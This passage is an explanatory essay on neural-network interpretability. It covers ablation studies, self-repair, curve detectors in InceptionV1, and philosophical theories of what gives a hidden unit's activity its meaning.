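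A unit can be useful even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two units both detect wheels, and the next step takes the larger of their activations. If both activations are 1, removing either unit leaves the result at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who removed units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such redundancy in trained networks, where several units represented the same features. This redundancy may explain some of the disagreement about selectivity. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but when they removed many units together, their results suggested that selectivity is beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the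 benefit as mild.

Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In models of several families and sizes, later components changed their behaviour and restored some of the lost effect. The amount of repair varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

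One cause is the step that normalises the size of the residual stream. In a simplified version, the stream is (8, 6), with a length of 10, and the model divides by the length to get (0.8, 0.6). The first number in the result is the score for the right answer. If a head supplied (5, 2) of the stream, removing it leaves (3, 4). The score would fall to 0.3 if the model still divided by 10, but the new length is 5, so the score is 0.6. The head directly supplied 0.5 of the original 0.8, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that counteract the removal.

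An ablation can exaggerate a unit's importance too. Suppose a unit's activation, h, is 5 on every input, and a later unit computes ReLU(s + h − 5), where s measures snow. With h at 5, the later unit's activation is s. If h is set to zero, the later unit's activation becomes zero unless s is above 5. The network may then stop recognising ski resorts, although h never carried any information about snow.

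Setting h to its average would avoid the problem in this example, but Morcos and colleagues found that in the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because a ReLU unit often outputs zero but may seldom output a value near its average.

Neuroscientists have met a similar difficulty with living brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Otchy and colleagues (2015) in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted zebra finches' singing at once, while a permanent lesion caused only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. The immediate disruption therefore does not show what the region does on its own.

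Recovery is ambiguous as well, because other circuits may take over. *Methods matter*, a review of techniques for disabling parts of the brain, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either area alone impairs the movements only temporarily, but damage to both impairs them persistently. In another songbird study, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in a song area. The song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days before it recovered, but some of the brain activity stayed abnormal, so the birds may have been producing the song in a partly different way.

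An ordinary ablation resembles sudden silencing, since the network's weights stay fixed and it can't learn to compensate. Retraining the network after removing units tests whether it can manage without them, rather than whether the original network used them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that one network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80 per cent of the filters in its most important layers. Those filters were important before the damage, even though the network could learn to do without them.

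To find out whether networks need to learn selective units, some researchers add a term to the training loss that encourages or discourages class selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and discouraging it made them more robust to natural changes in the images. It also found that selectivity matters for learning early in training. If a unit's main use was to help the network learn, removing it from the finished network would not show this.

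### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a reliable ablation leaves a unit's role undecided. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. The bed unit shows the difference. Suppose it has an activation of 1 on a photograph of a bedroom and affects the scores in one of two ways:

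| Role of the unit | Unit present or removed | Bedroom | Living room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to "bedroom" | Present | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Adds 1 to "bedroom" | Removed | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Subtracts 1 from "living room" | Present | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Subtracts 1 from "living room" | Removed | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

In both cases, the network classifies the photograph as a bedroom with the unit and as a living room without it. The unit's preferred input and its effect on accuracy are also the same, so neither can distinguish the two roles, but the scores differ. Removing the unit leaves the gap between the "living room" and "kitchen" scores at 1.5 if the unit supports "bedroom", and widens it to 2.5 if the unit suppresses "living room".

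Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a component performs, then work out which later quantities should change under an intervention, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Predicting only that accuracy will fall is too vague, because intervening on components with many different roles would have that effect. Steering and measures of contribution can supply some of the missing detail, since they give separate results for each output.

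### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Some of the best evidence that a preferred input can lead to an accurate account of a unit comes from a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron detects curves at a particular orientation. They chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and few enough layers precede these neurons for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

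The synthetic images all showed curves, even when the researchers added a reward for variety. Cammarata and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that accompanies curves in photographs. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. They suggest several explanations, such as wheel spokes and clock markings, but do not settle on one.

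A synthetic image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the researchers used photographs to study one of the neurons across its full range of activations. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The groups separated clearly by activation. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthetic image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle.

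Many of the patches that excited the neuron most showed clocks, so those patches alone might have suggested that it was a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the neuron's incoming weights, which shows what drives the neuron on each patch. They then turned the result into a picture and found that the neuron was responding to the curves.

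Strong responses are rare, and the neuron is active on only 11 per cent of patches. The researchers therefore also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and their pictures show faint curves in many patches Cammarata had classed as unrelated. This is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if someone outside the project had labelled the patches.

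A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activation changes as one property of the input varies. When the researchers varied the orientation of natural curves, each neuron responded most at its preferred angle and less on either side, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose. The researchers also drew curves from scratch, and some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons kept responding across a wide range of radii and despite changes in colour and brightness. They responded less to sharp angles, and more as the researchers rounded the angles into curves. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less reliable than a simple description suggests.

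The incoming weights show how the network produces these responses. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the weights to work out how the network builds curve neurons from earlier detectors for lines and edges. They then used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a mistaken account would be unlikely to reproduce the responses.

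But the comparison tests only how the neurons respond to inputs. To test how the network uses them, researchers would replace InceptionV1's natural neurons with the hand-built ones and measure how well the network still classified photographs.

The next layer contains detectors for spirals, boundaries and three-dimensional shapes, and curves would be useful for detecting all of these. One of the layer's channels first looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. These responses suggest what the curve neurons might be for, but they do not show how much any later unit depends on them. Cammarata and colleagues also used the curve neurons to trace outlines in photographs. The neurons therefore carry enough information for people to trace curves, but the network may not use it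 in the same way.

| Evidence | What it supports | Did the preferred input supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Curves at one orientation strongly excite the neuron | Yes |
| Photographs at every strength | Weaker responses follow the same pattern | Only the strongest examples |
| Tuning curves and drawings | The neuron responds to curves in general, over a range of radii | No, but it suggested what to draw |
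| Incoming weights | The network builds the neuron from lines and edges | No |
| Hand-built neurons | The account of the incoming weights reproduces the responses | No |
| Detectors in the next layer | Curves may help to detect more complex shapes | No |

The researchers got the right hypothesis from the preferred input at the start. They say they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and months of further work supported that understanding. This is a success for the method, but most of the evidence concerns what excites the neurons and how. The hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's curvature network merely looked like bar detectors, which is a reason not to infer a unit's use from clean tuning alone.

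The curve neurons are also a favourable case. The researchers chose them because they were easy to study, and acknowledge that not every neuron is meaningful. In deeper layers, researchers can't draw what a unit responds to as simply or vary it one property at a time, and they have many more layers to trace. Success with ten early neurons therefore can't be used to estimate how often a preferred input would correctly show what other units do.

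Even the account of curves was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve features missing from the well-studied family of neurons. Some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret helped represent features they could interpret. Finding every neuron's preferred input in the layer would not have revealed the missing detectors, because each was a direction that no single neuron represented.

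## Whether a unit can have a meaning of its own

Two researchers can agree on everything that excites a hidden unit and everything its activity changes, and still disagree about what the unit means. If grass excites the unit and the network uses the unit to recognise sheep, one researcher might hold that it means grass and the other that it means sheep. More measurements may not resolve their disagreement, because the researchers differ on what gives an internal state its meaning.

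In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that philosophers do not agree on what determines content. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, report an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in which some people thought of representations mainly as carrying information and others mainly in terms of their effects. None of this requires a network to understand anything consciously. Shea sets consciousness aside, and his account covers processes such as the adjustments pedestrians make without noticing to avoid bumping into people.

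### What would make a meaning intrinsic

The weights up to a unit determine the map a(x) from an input x to the unit's activation. A property of the unit is intrinsic if every unit with the same map has it, whatever the rest of the network computes.

A unit's preferred input is intrinsic in the sense that it depends only on a(x), the unit's activation on input x. The search for it does not use the later layers. The unit's meaning would be intrinsic only if it also depended only on a(x). If the meaning also depends on the later layers, the network's training or a person's interpretation, two units can have the same preferred input but different meanings.

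An intrinsic property in this sense does not belong to the unit alone, since the unit's activation a(x) depends on all the earlier layers. The preferred input is also only an array of numbers, and calling it a picture of a dog depends on facts about cameras and dogs. If engineers fed the same network sound recordings converted to images, the unit would have the same preferred array, but the array would no longer have anything to do with dogs.

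Even if a unit has a meaning of its own, that meaning need not be its preferred input. Units can share a preferred input and still respond very differently to other inputs, so a meaning that depended only on a(x), the unit's activation on input x, would more plausibly depend on its responses to all inputs than on its preferred input alone.

### Three units to compare

Three imaginary units help to separate the main accounts of content:

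- **The dog unit** is active on photographs of dogs and on nothing else, but it has no outgoing connections.
- **The snow unit** is active on snow. In one network, later layers use it only to raise the score for "ski resort". Engineers copy it, with all its earlier layers, into a second network that controls a car, where its activity lowers the speed.
- **The grass unit** is most active on grass. Most of the training photographs with grass also contain sheep, and later layers use the unit only to raise the score for "sheep".

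The dog unit raises the question of what makes a state a representation at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the representational status question. The grass unit raises the question of which content a representation has. The snow unit extends the earlier example of two networks that add, in which units with identical responses had opposite effects.

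| What gives a state its content | Dog unit | Snow unit | Grass unit | Status of the preferred input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information it carries | Dogs | Snow in both networks | Grass and sheep | Evidence |
| The parts that use it | Nothing | Ski resorts, then slippery roads | Sheep | Evidence, if the training data are known |
| Its role in the whole system | Half a role, with no effects | Two roles with the same causes | A step from grass to sheep | Evidence about part of the role |
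| Its part in success at a task | Nothing | Ski resorts, then slippery roads | Sheep | Evidence, if the task is known |
| An interpreter's purposes | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Neither, but it can suggest a useful description |

None of these accounts makes the preferred input itself the meaning. They differ in what else a researcher would have to know.

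### Information about the input

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of natural information, which *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains as lawful covariation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anybody counts them. Similarly, the dog unit carries information about dogs even though it has no effects.

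A unit usually carries information about several things at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs contain grass, and the grass unit is active on exactly those. Another object, sheep, also appears in 100 photographs, 90 of which contain grass. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the unit's activity carries about 0.47 bits of information about grass and 0.34 about sheep. If sheep appeared in exactly the photographs with grass, the two numbers would be equal and would give no reason to choose grass over sheep as the unit's meaning.

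Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in the visual cortex. A cell that responds to an edge also carries information about the boundary between two objects and about part of a texture. If carrying information about something is enough to represent it, the cell represents all three.

The information a unit carries also depends on the collection of photographs. In a new collection where sheep appear in a tenth of the photographs with grass and a tenth of those without, the grass unit carries no information about sheep, although none of its weights has changed. So the unit's activation for each input array is intrinsic, but its information about things in the world is not strictly so. People in machine learning often use "representation" in a weak sense that requires only this intrinsic relation. As Baker and colleagues explain, any function of the data that isn't constant represents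 the data in this sense. Every working unit then has intrinsic content, even in a network with random weights.

The main objection is that carrying information is too common to be enough for meaning. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of smoke, which indicates fire but does not represent it. Also, if a unit's meaning were just the information it carries, the unit could never misrepresent anything. A wolf activating the dog unit would not be an error, because the unit would carry information about "dogs or wolves".

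Dretske replied by separating information from representation. A representation must also play a role in the system's processing, and it acquires its content during a learning period. If a unit learned to respond to dogs in that period, a later response to a wolf is an error. This account suits neural networks in one way, since their training usually ends at a definite step. But *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* identifies the learning period as the source of difficulty for Dretske's account. One familiar worry is that if the training photographs had included a wolf, it would have activated the unit too, so it is unclear why the unit learned "dog" rather than "dog or wolf".

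The reply is also incompatible with the idea that a unit can have a meaning of its own. If a unit must play a role in processing to represent something, the dog unit carries information about dogs without representing them.

### The parts that use the state

Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on what uses the state (its "consumer") rather than on what produces it. David Papineau illustrates her view in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. On her view, each call represents the circumstance in which the listener's response would help it survive.

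Millikan applies the idea to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from water with too much oxygen for them. The magnets respond only to the magnetic field. But following their pull helps the bacteria only if it leads to water with less oxygen, so Millikan takes the pull to represent the direction of that water.

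By the same reasoning, the grass unit means sheep. When it is active, later layers raise the "sheep" score, which reduces the network's training error only if the photograph contains a sheep. When a football pitch activates the unit, the unit misrepresents the photograph, even though it has correctly detected grass. The snow unit has a different content in each network, and the dog unit has no content because no later layer uses its output.

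The preferred input is then evidence of a unit's content only for someone who knows how the unit's causes relate to what later layers need. A picture of grass might suggest "sheep" to someone who has seen the training photographs, but not to anyone else. The unit's most common cause would not settle its content either. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, Millikan denies that statistically normal conditions fix content. A red face, for example, can be a sign of sunburn, exertion or embarrassment.

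Baker and colleagues define the consumer, or user, of a state as whatever process the state feeds into in carrying out a task. For a hidden unit, that process is the later layers. The definition doesn't require a small person inside the network who looks at the unit.

A more serious objection is that a consumer's needs often fit several descriptions. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey. They still debate whether the activity represents "frog food" or "small moving objects", as Baker and colleagues note. The grass unit could likewise mean "sheep", "woolly animal" or "photograph that people label as a sheep".

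A defender can reply that explaining the network's success narrows the choice of meanings. If the training photographs also include llamas, raising the "sheep" score for every woolly animal would often be an error, which counts against "woolly animal" as the unit's meaning. But what counts as an error depends on the labels. If the people who labelled the photographs had called goats sheep, the network would have learned to give goats a high "sheep" score. On this account, the labels give the outputs their meaning and, through the later layers, also help to fix the meaning of hidden units.

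### Role in the whole system

Functional role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, holds that a state's meaning is its role in the whole system. The usual example is the word "and". A person understands it by being able to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each of those from the combined sentence. Nobody learns its meaning by finding an object it refers to. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, among others, developed accounts of this kind.

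A hidden unit's role includes what activates it, what other activity it combines with and what it changes. The grass unit's meaning is then a step from grass to sheep, rather than either one alone. The dog unit has only part of a role, because it is activated but changes nothing. The two copies of the snow unit are activated by the same thing but differ in the rest of their role, so their meanings overlap without being the same.

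A unit's preferred input is more relevant on this account than on Millikan's, because this account treats what activates a unit as part of its meaning. But the preferred input covers only some of the unit's causes and none of its effects.

The standard objection to equating a unit's meaning with its exact role in the network is that meanings would change too easily. One training step changes many weights, which slightly changes the role of almost every unit. Almost no unit would keep its meaning from one step to the next, and two separately trained networks would never have a meaning in common.

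Defenders usually reply that similar roles are enough for similar meanings. Neural stitching, which Baker and colleagues describe, tests one kind of similarity. Researchers feed the internal activity of one network into the later layers of another and measure how well the combined network performs. If performance hardly falls, the two networks have compatible representations. But compatibility isn't enough for shared meaning, because the snow unit works well in both the scene classifier and the car even though their later layers use it for different purposes.

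### Success at a task

Shea's theory, varitel semantics, combines information with use. He starts from the idea that a state's content must depend on how the state arises from input, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results. He then looks for the information that explains how a system succeeds at a task. The task must be something the system does robustly, and a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilised it.

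The training of a classifier fits this description. Suppose someone asks why the network with the grass unit labels sheep correctly. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, the unit is active on 90 of the 100 that contain sheep and on only 10 of the other 900. This connection with sheep explains the success directly, whereas the unit's connection with grass explains it only because grass and sheep occur together. Shea requires the information to play an "unmediated" role in the explanation, so the grass unit represents sheep. If engineers instead used the unit to control a lawn sprinkler and trained the system to water grass, the unit would represent grass.

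A unit's preferred input is evidence of what the unit means only when combined with knowledge of the network's task. The same picture suggests the right meaning for the unit in the sprinkler but the wrong one for the unit in the sheep classifier.

Because Shea's theory relies on a system's history, it faces the Swampman objection, named after an imaginary person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The equivalent here is a network whose random weights happen to match a trained network's exactly. The two networks would have the same preferred inputs and outputs, but the theory implies that the random network's units have no content, because nothing has stabilised its behaviour. It seems odd that two identical networks could differ in this way.

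A defender can reply that content is supposed to explain success. The trained network labels sheep correctly because training kept the weights that carried useful information about sheep. The random network succeeds by luck, so its success can't be explained this way. The difference also wouldn't last long in practice, because engineers who keep the lucky network for its good results have begun to select it.

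For language models, the harder problem may be deciding which task matters. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that developers train these models on one objective and then adjust them on others. The models also perform tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do. A unit could represent one thing when the model predicts text and another when it judges grammar.

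### A test for real networks

Harding turns ideas that these accounts have in common into a test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

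To test the first criterion, a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Joshi and colleagues interpret such evidence the same way. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, researchers may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

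Testing for use requires an intervention. If g is a probe, h the activations on one input and H the entropy of the probe's prediction, the altered activations a(h) must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The intervention must make the probe less certain. If the probe's probability for "sheep" moves from 90 to 50 per cent, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. Harding requires this for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers decode the information. The intervention must also leave information about other properties nearly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the system was using the targeted information.

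The dog unit fails this test, because changing it has no effect on the output. Intervening on the grass unit alone cannot show whether the network uses its information about sheep or about grass, because any change that removes the sheep information also removes the grass information. Harding accepts that her conditions are demanding and that researchers will have to relax them.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the activations so that the probes' output moves towards "noun", leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the judgement improves. In the football pitch case, moving the grass unit's activation towards "no sheep" would improve the answer, so the unit can misrepresent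 sheep.

None of the criteria involves a preferred input. Harding also argues that a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole pattern, which makes it hard to defend the idea that one activation has a meaning of its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria and holds that the things that carry content are not generally individual neurons.

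*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes it less general, and so less useful in explanations. For example, Harding's test would treat the two copies of the snow unit separately, even though both respond to snow. One reply is that the copies do contribute differently to success, and that someone who wants to describe what they share can still say that both carry information about snow. *Representation in large language models* also drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

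Trained models, like imaginary ones, can contain information that they don't use. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts. The networks met several but failed those about causality.

### Counting only what the network uses

In April 2026, Walker and colleagues proposed the definition of a feature described earlier, which requires a feature to influence the output. The dog unit detects dogs, but by that definition dogs are not a feature of its network.

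Under this definition, the effect on the output decides whether there is a feature, but unlike in Millikan's account, the feature is named after what is in the input. In an example from Walker and colleagues, a network uses whiskers to classify an image as a cat, and the feature is whiskers, not cats. By the same reasoning, the feature behind the grass unit is grass. So once a separate test has established that the network uses a feature, a preferred input can be good evidence of what that feature is.

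Walker and colleagues tested their approach on pictures of clothing that they had tinted in ten colours. In some versions the colour was closely related to the type of clothing, and in others it was random. A linear probe could identify the colour from the network's activations even when it was random and so didn't help with the task. This is a real case similar to the dog unit, although the network might still have used the colour slightly.

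They then trained probes on centroids instead of activations. A centroid has one number for each unit:

μᵢ = Σⱼ ∂yⱼ/∂hᵢ

This adds up the effects that a tiny change in unit i's activation, hᵢ, would have on all the outputs yⱼ. For the dog unit, the sum is always zero. The probes could identify the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task, so centroids distinguished used from unused information better than activations did.

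Centroids can miss some uses of a unit, however. If a unit raises the "sheep" score by 1 and lowers the "goat" score by 1, its effects add up to zero, although it helps to separate the two animals. And if a unit affects the outputs by fixed weights, this sum is the same for every input, so we cannot use it to tell when the feature is present.

The main objection to any definition based on use is that it leaves out information that may become useful later. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory helps the person understand the language only once they have learned more. Similarly, an engineer could attach a new output to the dog unit and have a working dog detector at once, without changing anything before the unit.

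Walker and colleagues could reply that dogs become a feature when the engineer adds the connection, and that until then the network only carries information about them. This is consistent, but it makes "feature" describe the whole network rather than the unit. Joshi and colleagues prefer a neutral definition, in which a feature is a subspace of the activations, such as a direction, and researchers need further evidence to call it meaningful. The neutral definition is better for finding candidate features, and the stricter one for explaining what the network does.

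### Meaning as an interpreter's gloss

Frances Egan, who wrote *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), holds that a theory of how a system computes can describe the computation mathematically, without saying what its states are about. She treats content as a gloss that researchers add, a description that connects the computation with the ability they want to explain. The gloss can be useful without naming a further property of the state.

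The grass unit's computation consists of the map a(x) and the later calculations that depend on it. Two researchers could agree about everything in the network and still give the unit different names because they want to explain different things. One explaining why the network recognises sheep might call it a sheep unit, while one explaining why the network mistakes a football pitch for a flock might call it a grass unit.

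The way researchers make preferred inputs fits this view well. An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers keep adjusting the search until people can understand the pictures, and compares this with exploratory data analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot also confirm it. If researchers chose the procedure because it produces readable pictures, those pictures cannot show that the network's units are readable. Such a picture shows only the most understandable aspect of what a unit contributes.

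On Egan's view, meaning is only a gloss, but people can still be wrong about what a unit means, because a gloss has to fit the computation and help to explain something. The label "grass" lets us predict when the grass unit will be active, and "sheep" lets us explain why its activity usually helps the network to give the right answer. "Violin" does neither, so it would be the wrong label even if someone claimed that it suited their purposes.

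Baker and colleagues conclude that different kinds of research need different ideas of representation, so they see less point in asking which one is real. Researchers can still ask whether a network has the structure that a particular description attributes to it. For the grass unit, that means checking whether grass activates it, whether it raises the "sheep" score, and whether grass and sheep appeared together in the training photographs. A preferred input gives direct evidence about only the first.
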